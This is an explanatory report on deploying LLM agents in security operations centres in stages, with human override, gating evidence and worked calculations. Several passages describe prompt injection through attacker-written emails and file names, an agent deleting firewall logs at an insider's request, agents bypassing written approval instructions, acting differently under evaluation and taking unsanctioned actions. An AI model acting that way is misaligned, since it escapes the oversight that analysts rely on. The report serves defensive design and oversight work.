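# Staged deployment of AI agents in security operations: read-only, recommendation and automatic remediation, with human override

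## Security operations, AI agents and the three modes

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks and responds to them. Its analysts work from alerts, which detection tools issue when they find a possible attack. Organisations have begun to give some of this work to AI agents built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind ChatGPT. Government guidance advises doing this in stages. At first the agent only reads and reports. Next it proposes actions for a person to approve. Finally it carries out some actions itself, while people keep the power to stop or reverse them.

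### Alerts and the analysts who handle them

Most alerts begin as log entries. Sign-ins, file downloads and settings changes leave records scattered across many systems. A security information and event management system (SIEM) collects those records in one place, lets analysts search them, and raises an alert when activity matches a rule or departs from a baseline of normal behaviour. An endpoint detection and response tool (EDR) watches individual computers and can cut one off from the network. A security orchestration, automation and response platform (SOAR) runs scripted responses, called playbooks, when particular kinds of events occur. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) includes quarantining a system, blocking network traffic and revoking credentials among its examples of automated response.

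An analyst first triages an alert, deciding whether it is harmless, needs investigation or needs action. According to Rapid7, a security vendor, frontline analysts (Level 1 and Level 2) usually do this work, following documented playbooks and aiming for a quick assessment rather than a deep investigation. If the alert looks like a real attack, someone has to contain the attack, for example by isolating a computer or disabling an account. Containment is the urgent part of remediation, which is any change to a live system that stops an attack or repairs its effects.

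Detection rules can produce false positives (alerts when there was no attack) and false negatives (attacks that raised no alert). Loosening a rule to catch more attacks generally produces more false positives. According to the Directorate's guide, too many false positives is the more common problem, because security teams tend to collect too much data and then struggle to write good rules for it.

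### How an agent differs from a script

Automatic response is older than LLMs and does not need them, because an engineer can set the condition and the response in advance. For example, Microsoft's Entra ID, which many organisations use to sign in their staff, can apply fixed policies to risky accounts. Entradiff's *Identity Protection Policies* (2026), a page that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, records one such policy for users who sign in without passwords. Under it, Entra ends a user's sessions after certain risk detections, such as sign-ins from places too far apart for the user to have travelled between them.

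An LLM agent chooses its steps as it works. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes such a system as an LLM connected to external tools, data sources, memory and planning workflows so that it can work towards a goal that nobody has fully specified. For example, an agent asked to check whether a sign-in was genuine might query the sign-in log, find an unfamiliar device, and then look up when that device first appeared, without anyone having programmed that last step in advance. This flexibility is much of the attraction, because the rigid rules of SOAR platforms often fail to adapt to new attack patterns (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, 2025).

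The same flexibility makes an agent harder to check in advance. The six agencies warn that identical prompts can lead to different actions, and that a model may produce plausible but false information where its knowledge has gaps. They also warn of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. This is a particular problem in a SOC, where much of what an agent reads, such as phishing emails, file names and web addresses, comes from attackers. Scripts can also fail, as when a badly configured SOAR platform misclassifies ordinary behaviour as an incident and cuts off a legitimate user. But an engineer can read a script and work out which actions it could take, whereas the surest way to limit an agent's actions is to restrict its permissions.

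### Three modes, defined by permission

For that reason the modes follow the agent's permissions, and the quality of the model does not enter into the definition.

| Mode | What the agent may do | What has to happen before a live system changes |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Query systems and write reports | A person decides on the change and makes it |
| Recommendation | Also propose a specific action | A person approves the proposal |
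| Auto-remediation | Carry out permitted actions itself | Nothing further, though people can stop or reverse the action |

An agent's permissions determine its mode, regardless of how capable the model is or what its owner calls it. An agent that can only read data is in read-only mode, and one that can disable accounts without human approval is in auto-remediation mode. The six agencies give a hypothetical example of why permissions matter. A company gives a software-updating agent broad write access, and a malicious insider asks it to install a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both.

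Recommendation mode needs the most care because approval can be enforced in different ways. In the stricter arrangement, the agent has no permission to change anything, and the analyst carries out the proposal from their own account. In a looser arrangement, the agent's software has the permission, and a separate control blocks the command until someone approves it. That control has to be outside the model, because an agent restrained only by a written instruction to ask first can still act without asking. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that LLM agents may bypass such instructions in pursuit of a goal. By the definition above, an agent with no other restraint is already in auto-remediation mode.

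Closing an alert is a borderline case. It changes no account or computer, but if nobody looks at the alert again, closing it amounts to a decision to leave a possible attacker alone. It makes sense to treat the power to close alerts as an action with its own permission, and not as a harmless part of reading. (Some authors divide autonomy more finely; Mohsin and colleagues use five levels, from manual to fully autonomous.)

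### One alert in each mode

Suppose an employee's account signs in from Madrid and, 50 minutes later, from London. A rule by the security company Elastic, reproduced in detection.fyi's *Microsoft Entra ID Impossible Travel Sign-in*, matches two successful sign-ins to one account within 90 minutes if they are at least 500 km apart and imply a speed of at least 800 km/h. Madrid and London are roughly 1,260 km apart, which implies about 1,500 km/h, so the rule matches. Sign-ins from Paris and London, about 340 km apart, would not trigger it however short the gap.

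The alert is weak evidence by itself, because innocent habits can produce the same pattern as a stolen password. *Detecting and Remediating Impossible Travel*, a Microsoft blog post (assafyatziv, 2022), describes several. A laptop may send some of its traffic through a virtual private network (VPN) that exits in another country. A traveller's phone may switch between hotel Wi-Fi and a roaming connection that appears to come from home.

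In **read-only** mode, the agent gathers what an analyst would otherwise collect by hand. Elastic's investigation steps for a similar rule, *Microsoft 365 Portal Logins from Impossible Travel Locations*, start with the account's sign-in events and their network addresses. Microsoft's guide to investigating stolen sign-in tokens adds newly registered devices, new multifactor authentication methods, mailbox forwarding rules, unusual downloads and other accounts that signed in from the same address. A reader role is enough to follow Microsoft's guide, so the agent can do all of this without the power to change anything. Its report might trace the London sign-in to the employee's usual laptop on the company VPN, or to an unknown device that someone used to add a new authenticator app and start forwarding mail. Someone still has to ask the employee, and Microsoft advises assuming a breach if nobody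 can confirm that the activity was legitimate.

**Recommendation.** The agent proposes ending all of the account's sessions, and an analyst reads the evidence and approves the proposal. In Entra, ending the sessions takes a single command with its own permission, User.RevokeSessions.All. The command invalidates refresh tokens (the stored credentials that let an application renew its access) and browser session cookies, so the user has to sign in again. Microsoft notes that this can take a few minutes. Some access may last longer, because access tokens already issued last an hour by default, and Entra cannot directly cancel a session that another application issued for itself. An attacker who knows the password could also try to sign in again, so a sensible proposal might include a password reset or a temporary block. Automation without an LLM can also prepare a case and leave the action to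 a person. In Palo Alto Networks' *Impossible Traveler Response*, a fixed SOAR playbook for this kind of alert, the first response steps include manually disabling the user and manually clearing their sessions.

In **auto-remediation** mode, the agent ends the sessions as soon as its investigation points to a compromise, and the analyst learns of it afterwards. If the employee was only using a VPN, they lose a minute signing in again. If the agent also blocked the account, they stay locked out until an analyst checks their story and restores access. This mode is faster, which matters most at night, when a proposed action might wait hours for approval while the attacker reads mail.

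### Rejecting, stopping and reversing

An override is a person rejecting an agent's proposal, stopping its action or reversing it afterwards. The six agencies recommend controls at each stage: mandatory approval for decisions, live monitoring with the means to interrupt, and auditing and reversibility after the task. The EU's AI Act, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, similarly requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable human overseers to disregard, override or reverse a system's output and to stop the system in a safe state.

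Effective human override requires more than a button. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets out four conditions under which a person can reliably reduce a risk: some available action would avert it (causal power), they know that the risk is imminent and which action would help (epistemic access), they can perform that action (self-control), and they want to (fitting intentions). *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds practical questions about whether intervention is feasible, such as how often people have to intervene, how much effort it takes and how urgent it is. In a SOC, meeting these conditions requires time, information, authority and a tested way to undo the agent's action, and how much of each is needed depends on the form of override.

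- **Rejecting before.** The analyst needs enough time to look before the decision is due, and evidence beyond the agent's own summary. In the example that means the sign-in records themselves, and ideally a word with the employee. They also need the standing to refuse. Refusal has a price, since a wrong one leaves the attacker signed in.
- **Stopping during.** This works only if the action lasts long enough for someone to notice. Ending one account's sessions is a single command, with practically nothing to interrupt, whereas a run through 400 accounts could be halted at the twentieth if someone is watching and has the authority to halt it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners caution that agents can outpace human monitoring. Stopping halfway can also leave a mess. Where an organisation runs its own directory alongside Entra, Microsoft recommends resetting a compromised user's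 password twice, because a single reset may leave an opening for an attacker who holds the old credential. An agent that stops between the resets has not reached a safe state.
- **Reversing after.** Someone has to find out that the action was wrong, which requires a record of what the agent changed and why. They then need the permission to undo it. Microsoft requires a higher role for disabling an administrator's account than for disabling an ordinary one, and if restoring it takes the same role, an agent with that role could lock out an administrator whom the analyst on duty cannot let back in. The procedure needs a rehearsal as well. After a false positive the analyst can simply re-enable the account, but after a real attack they must first delete any devices and authentication methods that the attacker added.

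### Reversible and irreversible actions

Once an action has finished, a human can override it only by reversing it, and some actions cannot be reversed. An analyst can unblock an account or reconnect an isolated computer, but Microsoft warns administrators that nobody can recover the data on a wiped device. Because an irreversible action has to be right before it starts, the six agencies want human approval for actions that have high impact or are hard to undo. They give system resets and the deletion of critical records as examples of harmful errors, and they want requests to delete logs held until a person has reviewed them.

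Even a reversible action can do lasting harm. Re-enabling an account does not restore the hours in which a doctor or a payments clerk could not work, and Microsoft tells responders to weigh the business effect before they disable accounts. Waiting can also do irreversible harm, because nobody can recall a file once an attacker has copied it. The case for automatic containment is that a user whose session is wrongly ended only has to sign in again, while a session left open for an hour may let an attacker steal data. This argument is strong for ending sessions but weaker for disabling an account that runs a critical service, and it does not support wiping a laptop.

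An agent can therefore have different modes for different types of action. A team might let it end ordinary staff's sessions without approval, require approval before it disables any account, and not let it wipe devices at all. So a gate, the decision (and the evidence behind it) that moves an agent up a mode, applies to one type of action at a time. Permissions have to be equally fine-grained for this to work. When the agent acts on behalf of a signed-in user, the broad permission User.ReadWrite.All also covers ending sessions, but granting it for that purpose would let the agent make many other changes, moving it up a mode for several types of action without anyone having decided that it should.

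### Alert fatigue and automation bias

Alert fatigue is the loss of attention and care that comes from handling many alerts, most of them false. Analysts who have dismissed the same kind of alert all week have good reason to expect the next one to be harmless. The rare real attack looks much like the rest, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns in its SIEM guide that analysts may miss it or respond late. Fatigue also undermines the conditions for an effective override. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) includes freedom from fatigue in the self-control that an overseer needs, and *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) notes that poor working conditions can erode motivation and attention. An agent in recommendation mode can relieve some of this load by gathering the evidence, but it can also recreate the load if a queue of alerts becomes a queue of approval requests.

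Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence contradicts it. For example, the agent's report on the Madrid and London sign-ins might attribute them to a VPN and recommend no action, while the audit log shows a new authenticator app registered from London two minutes after the second sign-in. An analyst who opened the log would probably catch the error, but one who reads only the report has no reason to open it, particularly if the last fifty reports were right. The AI Act's rules on human oversight mention this bias, particularly for systems that give people recommendations, as an agent does in recommendation mode. The bias can lead an analyst to approve a needless lockout or to leave an intruder alone.

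Both problems are reasons not to treat human approval as a safeguard in itself. Security teams usually bring in an agent because analysts have more alerts than they can examine, yet recommendation mode relies on those same analysts to examine the agent's proposals. Improving the agent helps only partly, because when it makes fewer mistakes, reviewers have less practice in finding them and less reason to look. Auto-remediation removes the approval queue, but someone must still notice when an action was wrong, and the evidence may reach them as one more alert.

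## What frameworks and official guidance require at each gate

Researchers, security vendors and governments have published advice on giving agents more autonomy in steps. Most agree that an agent should start with low-risk work, have narrow permissions, and need a person's approval for anything that could do serious damage. Their advice is much vaguer about what an agent must do to pass each gate. None of it gives an accuracy figure that an agent must reach before it moves up, and the only figure for how long to check an agent's decisions is one security executive's rule of thumb.

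### A scale with a formula behind it

The most formal scheme is Mohsin and colleagues' five-level scale, modelled on the car industry's levels of driving automation. They assign each level a range of values for autonomy, *A*, where 0 means people do everything and 1 means the agent does.

| Level | *A* | What the agent does | Closest mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0 | Nothing | None |
| 1 | 0.2–0.4 | Ranks alerts and suggests steps | Read-only or recommendation |
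| 2 | 0.4–0.6 | Prepares actions and waits for approval | Recommendation |
| 3 | 0.7–0.8 | Carries out defined actions while analysts supervise | Auto-remediation |
| 4 | 0.9–1.0 | Runs most of the response while analysts audit it | Auto-remediation |

The right level depends on the task and on how far analysts trust the agent:

*A* = 1 − (λ₁*C* + λ₂*R*)(1 − *T*)

*C* is the complexity of the task, *R* its risk and *T* the trust, all between 0 and 1, and the two λs are the weights on complexity and risk. The human role is the remainder, *H* = 1 − *A*. Trust is *T* = α₁*E* + α₂*P* + α₃(1 − *U*), a weighted average of how well the agent explains itself (*E*), its past performance (*P*) and its certainty (1 − *U*).

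The formula can put one agent in different modes for different actions. In the impossible-travel example, both λs could be 0.5 and trust a low 0.2. These values are illustrative, because Mohsin and colleagues give none. If ending an employee's sessions has a complexity of 0.4 and a risk of 0.2, autonomy is 1 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.76, which is Level 3, so the agent would act alone. Disabling an account that runs a critical service might have the same complexity but a risk of 1. Autonomy would then be 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44, which is Level 2, so the agent would wait for approval.

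The score has serious problems as a gate. An agent with zero trust still scores 0.70 for ending sessions, the bottom of Level 3, so it could start at that level. With trust at 1, autonomy is 1 for every action, including wiping a laptop. The score also depends heavily on the weights. Raising both λs to 1 lowers the score for ending sessions from 0.76 to 0.52, a whole level, without any new evidence about the agent.

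The trust formula also lets a good explanation make up for poor performance. If its three weights are equal, an agent that scores 0.9 for explanation and 0.5 for performance gets the same trust score as one with those scores swapped. This seems like a flaw, since a persuasive explanation might lead an analyst to stop checking. Mohsin and colleagues state how much trust some tasks require, but in words rather than numbers, such as high for blocking a known malicious address and medium for sorting phishing emails with human review.

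### The test on a cyber range

Mohsin and colleagues tested their scheme on a cyber range, a simulated network where teams practise attack and defence. The range used 55 virtual machines to imitate a port. In each exercise, four attackers faced ten defenders, and the targets included depth sensors in the shipping channel, a conveyor belt for iron ore and a driverless train system. The defenders worked with CyberAlly, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT models.

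At first, people checked every alert CyberAlly flagged. As their trust grew, it moved to Level 2 for phishing and alert triage, then to a conditional Level 3 for low-risk tasks. By the final scenario, it was handling most routine work itself. Over the exercises, the share of false positives fell from 70% to 35%, investigation time from three hours to one, and average response time from 8 hours to 90 minutes.

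These are large gains, but they don't help much in deciding where the gate should be. The agent was promoted because analysts grew more confident in it, and Mohsin and colleagues give no error rate at each promotion. They describe no comparison group that faced the same attacks without the agent. They also trained the agent partly on data from the same series of exercises, which may have inflated its results. They call its misclassifications rare without counting them, and mention that analysts reversed some unintended blocks. Because the network was simulated, those blocks disrupted nobody's work, so evidence of the harm from wrong actions has to come from live SOCs.

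They also suggest shifting more work to the agent, under supervision, when incidents become more sophisticated or analysts' workload rises, which is harder to accept. Workload is not in their formula, and it is a poor reason to promote an agent. More alerts make autonomy more attractive without making the agent more accurate, and they leave people less time to catch mistakes.

### What counts as evidence that an agent is ready

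kfriedemann (2026), in *Crawl, Walk, Run*, sets out a more practical scheme on the security blog of Microsoft, which employs the author and sells AI tools for SOCs. In the crawl phase, analysts use an approved chatbot as a research assistant. In the walk phase, an LLM performs fixed steps within an automated workflow, such as summarising an alert, and a person approves any remediation. Agents that choose their own steps arrive only in the run phase.

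Each of the first two phases ends with a "readiness signal". Before walking, a team should have:

- regular and growing use of the chatbot
- an acceptable-use policy
- baseline figures to compare against, such as response times, the share of false positives and the hours an investigation takes

Before running, it should have:

- several LLM workflows in production, with measured gains in accuracy and efficiency
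- guardrails that it has validated
- governance controls that work and have passed an audit
- analysts who trust the AI's output enough to use it in investigations

A baseline and measured accuracy are much better evidence than heavy use or analysts' trust. Without a baseline, nobody can tell whether the agent has improved anything, and measured accuracy is directly relevant. Heavy use shows only that analysts find the tool convenient, and automation bias would produce trust just as surely as good performance would.

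For agents in the run phase, kfriedemann calls for three kinds of evidence to support every expansion of authority: accuracy on historical data, tests on simulated decisions, and a limited pilot with a kill switch. Historical data is the easiest to start with because a team can run the agent on old alerts without touching a live system. But the answers used to score the agent are often past analysts' decisions, some made in a hurry, so an agent that matches all of them also reproduces the analysts' mistakes. A pilot uses current alerts, but it may run for weeks without a real attack occurring.

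A single pass through the test cases could also mislead, because an agent that investigates the same alert twice may follow different paths and reach different conclusions. kfriedemann's remedy is to hard-code the overall workflow and let the model reason only at particular steps.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also want continuous evaluation used to decide when to expand an agent's scope. Their guidance, which CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced on 1 May, covers AI agents in general, so a SOC has to adapt it. They recommend testing the agent in a sandbox, having a red team attack it, and repeating the evaluation at different levels of autonomy and with different tools and models. Repeating it at different levels of autonomy is particularly relevant at a gate, because an agent that did well when it could only propose actions may behave differently once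 it can carry them out.

The agencies also say such tests are still weak. Small changes in wording can alter the results, the tests only partly reproduce live conditions, and agents may behave differently during evaluation. The agencies warn that these gaps make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably. This is hard to reconcile with using evaluations to decide whether an agent can move to the next stage. The best reading is probably that an agent should have to pass the tests, and that the team should still limit the damage the agent could do if the tests were wrong.

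Some numbers in this literature are not thresholds, though they can look like them. kfriedemann's guide cites research in which 99.18% of LLM-written detection rules compiled into working SIEM queries, but a query can compile and still miss the attack. The guide also cites Microsoft trials in which analysts with an AI assistant completed triage tasks 22–26% faster. This result supports giving analysts an assistant, but it has little bearing on whether an agent should disable accounts on its own.

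### Which actions keep their approval step

Even in the run phase, kfriedemann requires explicit human approval before an agent isolates a computer, disables an account or changes a firewall rule. Agents may create tickets and route notifications while people monitor them. They may search logs and write reports without supervision once extensive tests on labelled data have shown they are accurate. The scheme therefore has no gate to automatic remediation for containment actions, which matter most in a SOC, and an agent that has completed all three phases can still only recommend them.

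The six agencies are at least as cautious. They want human approval for high-impact actions, and they want organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, the second rule could exclude much SOC work even in read-only mode, because security logs contain a lot of sensitive information. The agencies leave each organisation to classify its own actions, which it should rank by impact, likelihood and reversibility. The people who design or operate the system, never the agent, decide where approval is necessary. Ending one employee's sessions might reasonably count as low-impact, but the agencies do not say whether it does.

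One proposal is for several agents to agree before one acts when the stakes are moderate, with human approval added when the stakes are high. Agreement may be less reliable than it seems, because agents that use the same model and read the same logs will probably make the same mistake.

Aaron Bugal, a field chief information security officer at Sophos, which sells managed detection and response services, takes a more permissive view. He told PCQuest that some protective steps, such as restricting a suspicious process or preventing a user from opening more sessions, can begin before an investigation is finished. He still wants people to be able to review, interrupt or redirect any response that could affect essential systems or disrupt users.

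kfriedemann and Bugal disagree over whether being easy to undo makes an action safe enough to automate. kfriedemann classes isolating a computer as high-impact even though someone can reconnect it, while Bugal accepts reversible precautions because waiting can also do harm. Both positions are defensible, and the answer probably differs between a receptionist's laptop and a hospital server, which is a reason to define the permitted action by its target as well as its type.

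Other official texts leave this question open. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of the six agencies, published interim advice on 20 August 2026 after several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned or unintended actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will eventually replace it. According to the technology news site DIGIT, the NCSC wants instructions to specify when an agent must stop and seek approval, and the level of human involvement to depend on the possible consequences. The NCSC also warns against relying on those instructions alone. During a long task, the agent may compress its earlier context and lose an important constraint, which is another reason to enforce approval outside the model.

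In the United States, NIST, the federal standards institute, took comments until 30 January 2026 on a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, which has a focus area on AI in cyber defence. The National Law Review lists human oversight of AI-mediated actions among the draft's themes. NIST is also developing more detailed security controls for AI systems, which would be a natural place to define a proper gate.

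### Permissions, records and a way to undo mistakes

The six agencies want each agent to have its own identity and only the access its task needs, with short-lived credentials for high-impact actions. They also want the system to check authorisation at every request, because checking only at start-up can leave an agent with access that somebody meant to withdraw. The agent must not be able to extend its own privileges.

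The agencies want logs to cover prompts, tool calls, and the agent's reasoning, decisions and actions, and they recommend isolating agents so that they cannot write to the logs. They admit that these logs can be very large and hard to search. Mitiga's *Autonomy Is Earned, Not Installed* (2026), a security vendor's blog post, offers a more useful test of the records, which is whether the team can use them after an incident to reconstruct why the agent acted. The post says an agent has too much authority if the team cannot do this.

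The agent also depends on the organisation's own logs. PCQuest advises testing whether applications still record important events under heavy load, and collecting logs from critical systems in near real time where a 15-minute delay would be too risky. An agent working from incomplete logs could pass a test on well-documented old cases and then fail on a live attack.

Mitiga also gives the clearest rule for entry to auto-remediation. Before a team lets an agent take an action, it should know how quickly it can reverse that action and who gets called when the agent is wrong. If the answers are vague, the agent stays in recommendation mode. The rule is based on its author's experience, including anti-fraud work at MasterCard and Intuit, and no study backs it. But it is easy to apply. For example, a team can disable a test account and time how long the night shift takes to restore it.

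"Rollback" has more than one meaning in this advice. The six agencies recommend keeping earlier versions of the agent so that a team can return to one that behaved well. Returning to an earlier version doesn't restore access for employees whom the faulty version has already locked out, so a team also needs a way to reverse the agent's actions, which Mitiga's rule covers.

Mitiga is less convincing on the earlier gate, the move into recommendation mode. It argues that a bad recommendation takes only a few minutes to review, but this assumes that the reviewer notices the mistake. A wrong proposal that an analyst approves does as much harm as the same action taken by the agent alone. This gate therefore needs a proper test of its own, including a test of the reviewers.

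The NCSC also says an agent is not ready for deployment if the organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions (quoted in Greenberg, *NCSC Releases New Guidance on Secure Agentic AI Deployment*). This broader minimum applies before any of the gates, including read-only mode.

### A rule of thumb for time

In PCQuest, Bugal advises teams to pay particular attention to the first 90–180 days, when they should review completed investigations to check whether the agent classified alerts correctly and responded appropriately. He offers no data for the range. The review takes place after an autonomous system has gone live, so it is not quite a trial that the agent must pass first. A cautious team could use the same length of time for a shadow run, in which the agent's decisions have no effect.

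Days are an awkward unit because a large SOC might see hundreds of compromised accounts in 90 days while a small one might see two, too few to learn much about how often its agent misses a real attack. A calculated minimum number of cases, with real attacks and false alarms counted separately, would be more informative.

### The two gates side by side

The schemes do not use the same stages, so the table places each requirement at the gate it fits best. The six agencies' rules on permissions and logging apply in every mode.

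| Gate | Accuracy | Length of trial | Permissions | Logging | Rollback | Who signs off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only to recommendation | Measured gains in fixed workflows; no pass mark (kfriedemann) | None given | Limited data access; a person approves any remediation (kfriedemann) | Tool calls, decisions and actions (six agencies) | Return to an earlier version of the agent (six agencies) | None given |
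| Recommendation to auto-remediation | Historical data, simulated decisions and a limited pilot; no pass mark (kfriedemann, who excludes containment) | None given before launch; 90–180 days of review after it (Bugal in PCQuest) | Minimum access; short-lived credentials for high-impact actions (six agencies) | Every decision attributable and possible to reconstruct (Mitiga) | Tested, fast undo and a person to call (Mitiga) | None given |

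The blanks in the last column are surprising. The six agencies want organisations to define who owns the risk and who is accountable for errors, but they name no role that approves a promotion. The head of the SOC is an obvious candidate, but the SOC benefits from faster containment while other departments suffer the wrongful lockouts. It would make sense to require a second signature from whoever runs the affected systems.

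Only Bugal's 90–180 days and the autonomy ranges of Mohsin and colleagues come close to a threshold, and neither source gives evidence that its numbers work better than others.

### Moving an agent back down

All of these schemes go into more detail about how an agent gains autonomy than about how it loses it. In the formula of Mohsin and colleagues, autonomy falls whenever trust does, but they leave kill switches and fallback procedures to future work. The six agencies come closest to a demotion rule. They want organisations to:

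- withdraw access and autonomy in response to failures
- lower an agent's trust score when it behaves anomalously
- set triggers that restrict its permissions automatically when it does something unexpected
- give priority to reviewing cases where the agent hit a guardrail or a person refused its action

They do not specify how many failures are too many, or how a demoted agent can earn its permissions back.

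Suppose an agent has permission to end sessions, and the company's VPN provider starts routing traffic through a new country. The agent begins logging out innocent employees. A trigger could remove that permission after, say, five confirmed mistakes in a day. The agent could then only recommend ending sessions, but it could keep investigating. The trigger must be outside the agent's control. It can reasonably act on much less evidence than a promotion would need, because a team can restore the permission the next morning if the alarm was false.

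After a demotion, though, every action the agent used to take waits for an analyst, possibly in the middle of an attack, and an attacker who knew what triggers demotion might cause it deliberately. The team therefore needs enough analysts to absorb the work who are practised in manual investigation. kfriedemann recommends rotating analysts between AI-assisted and manual investigations and running some exercises without AI. This advice is meant to prevent the loss of skills, but it would also make demotion a realistic option.

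According to CIR Magazine's report on the NCSC's August advice, organisations should have an emergency shutdown for their agents. Shutting down an agent prevents further mistakes, but it also halts the agent's investigations and does not restore access to accounts it has already blocked.

Sometimes an agent should move down a stage even though nothing has gone wrong. Mohsin and colleagues warn that a model's performance can drift over time and that regular retraining raises questions about who is responsible for its reliability. A vendor may also replace the underlying model with one that is better on average but worse at one action, and the trial record then no longer describes the agent in use. A new model should therefore go through at least a short shadow run before it is given the old one's permissions, although none of these schemes requires this.

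## How much evidence a gate needs: the calculations

The published schemes give no pass marks, but a security team can work out its own with simple arithmetic. The five calculations below use round numbers as illustrative inputs, which a team should replace with its own.

### Base rates

A SOC receives 10,000 alerts, of which 1% are attacks. Its agent catches 95% of the attacks and wrongly acts on 1% of the 9,900 harmless alerts, which makes 95 right interventions and 99 wrong ones. The agent has judged about 99% of the alerts correctly, but more than half of its interventions affect innocent users.

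Catching more attacks hardly helps. Even if the agent caught all 100, it would make 99 wrong interventions. If it wrongly acted on only 0.1% of harmless alerts, it would make about 10 wrong interventions, and nine in ten of its interventions would be right.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) works through a harder case, a small site with a million log records and two intrusions a day, where each intrusion touches ten records. If a detector caught every intrusion and had a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 records, two thirds of its alarms would be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), most machine-learning detectors still had false alarm rates around 1 in 100. An agent that handles alerts has an easier job than Axelsson's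 detector, because other tools have already discarded most of the harmless records.

The base rate also affects how well a test result predicts performance in live work. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of recorded company logs and had LLM agents investigate 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 18% of which were attacks. Their system, AIDA, caught 96.9% of the attacks, and about 95% of the alerts it escalated were real attacks (218 of 230). With the same error rates in a queue where 1% of alerts are attacks, only about 45% of escalated alerts would be real. AIDA only passes alerts to analysts, so its false alarms waste analysts' time. In that same queue, an agent that disabled accounts on the same evidence would lock out more innocent people than attackers.

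### Trial size

An agent with error rate *e* gets through *n* independent cases without a mistake with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *e* gives about 3/*n*, the highest error rate that a trial with no mistakes fails to rule out at 95% confidence. So 300 cases without a mistake support a claim that the error rate is below 1%, and 3,000 support a claim that it is below 0.1%. If the agent makes one mistake, the team needs about 475 cases to support the 1% claim.

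A small trial provides little evidence that an agent's error rate is low. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) calculate that after ten approvals without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as 25.9%. They work for Pheo, which makes a tool that controls agents' actions, so they benefit if customers distrust simpler rules, but their arithmetic is easy to check.

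A team needs these numbers separately for each type of action and each type of mistake. A large SOC can collect 300 harmless alerts in hours, but attacks take much longer. *From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,000 alerts a day for a large enterprise and puts the median organisation at roughly 100. If 1% of alerts are attacks, the large enterprise needs a month to see 300 attacks and the median organisation needs most of a year. If only a fifth of those attacks call for ending a session, both need five times as long to see 300 cases for that action.

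The cases must also be independent, but alerts often aren't. In the test by Tsegai and colleagues, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two detection rules, both triggered by someone probing a web server. A hundred alerts from one scan are closer to one case than to a hundred. Only two alerts involved an attacker gaining higher privileges, and an agent that got both right could still be wrong about such attacks up to 78% of the time.

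If the count restarts after each mistake, an agent at the limit of what the team will tolerate still earns promotion, only later. Under the rule that Taneja and Weber describe, an agent needs 59 approvals in a row to show an error rate below 5%, and any rejection sends it back to zero. They calculate that reaching such a run takes 392 approvals on average, and present this as the rule's drawback. But that average is for an agent whose true error rate is exactly 5%. The 95% confidence applies to a trial whose length the team fixed in advance, not to the best stretch of a long record, so a team should set the number of cases first and count every error.

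Even at a 0.5% error rate, 1,000 unattended actions bring five expected failures and a 99.3% chance of at least one. It may be easier to set the target rate from the number of wrongful lockouts the organisation can accept. If the agent takes 2,000 actions a quarter and two mistakes are acceptable, the target is 0.1%. Showing that the agent meets it takes 3,000 error-free cases, or four and a half months of actions.

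### When to act without asking

Call the probability of an attack *p*, the harm of a wrong action *H*, and the loss avoided by not waiting *L*. Acting at once costs (1 − *p*)*H* on average, because the harm occurs only if there was no attack. Waiting costs *pL*. The agent should act when waiting costs more, which means when

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *L*)

If *L* is 20, the threshold for a laptop whose wrongful isolation does 1 unit of harm (*H* = 1) is 1/21, or about 5%. For a critical server with *H* at 50, the threshold is 50/70, or about 71%.

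The agent in the base-rate example was right in 49% of its interventions, which is enough for it to act without approval on laptops. Its 194 interventions there would avoid 1,900 units of loss and do 99 units of harm. On critical servers the same interventions would do 4,950 units of harm, so the agent should ask for approval first.

*L* is only the loss from the delay, which is usually less than the total damage from the attack. If an analyst answers requests within a minute, *L* might fall from 20 to 1, which would raise the laptop threshold to 50%. An agent could therefore reasonably isolate laptops by itself at three in the morning, when analysts may be slow to answer, but ask permission at noon. The formula also assumes that the analyst would decide correctly. If analysts often approve wrong actions or reject right ones, asking them is worth less than the formula implies.

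Choosing *H* and *L* requires a judgement about the business. The dilemma is older than LLM agents. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that responding to every signal is costly when attackers are rare, but ignoring the signals makes the detection system useless.

### Why confidence scores need calibration

The threshold works only if the agent's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the alerts it scores at 70% turn out to be attacks. An agent that reports 90% when it is right half the time will clear the server's threshold when it should have asked a human. A team can check calibration by grouping past cases by score and calculating the share of attacks in each group. The team can then fit a correction that adjusts the raw scores to match those shares.

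Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) simulated the effect in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*. They ran two conventional classifiers, a logistic regression and a random forest, on a public set of labelled network traffic and treated each record as an alert. They weighted a missed attack ten times as heavily as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 1/11, or about 9%, by the same formula as above. They then compared three rules for escalating an alert.

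| Rule | Missed attacks (logistic regression / random forest) | False alarms (logistic regression / random forest) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score of at least 50% | 23,693 / 27,400 | 12,959 / 12,034 |
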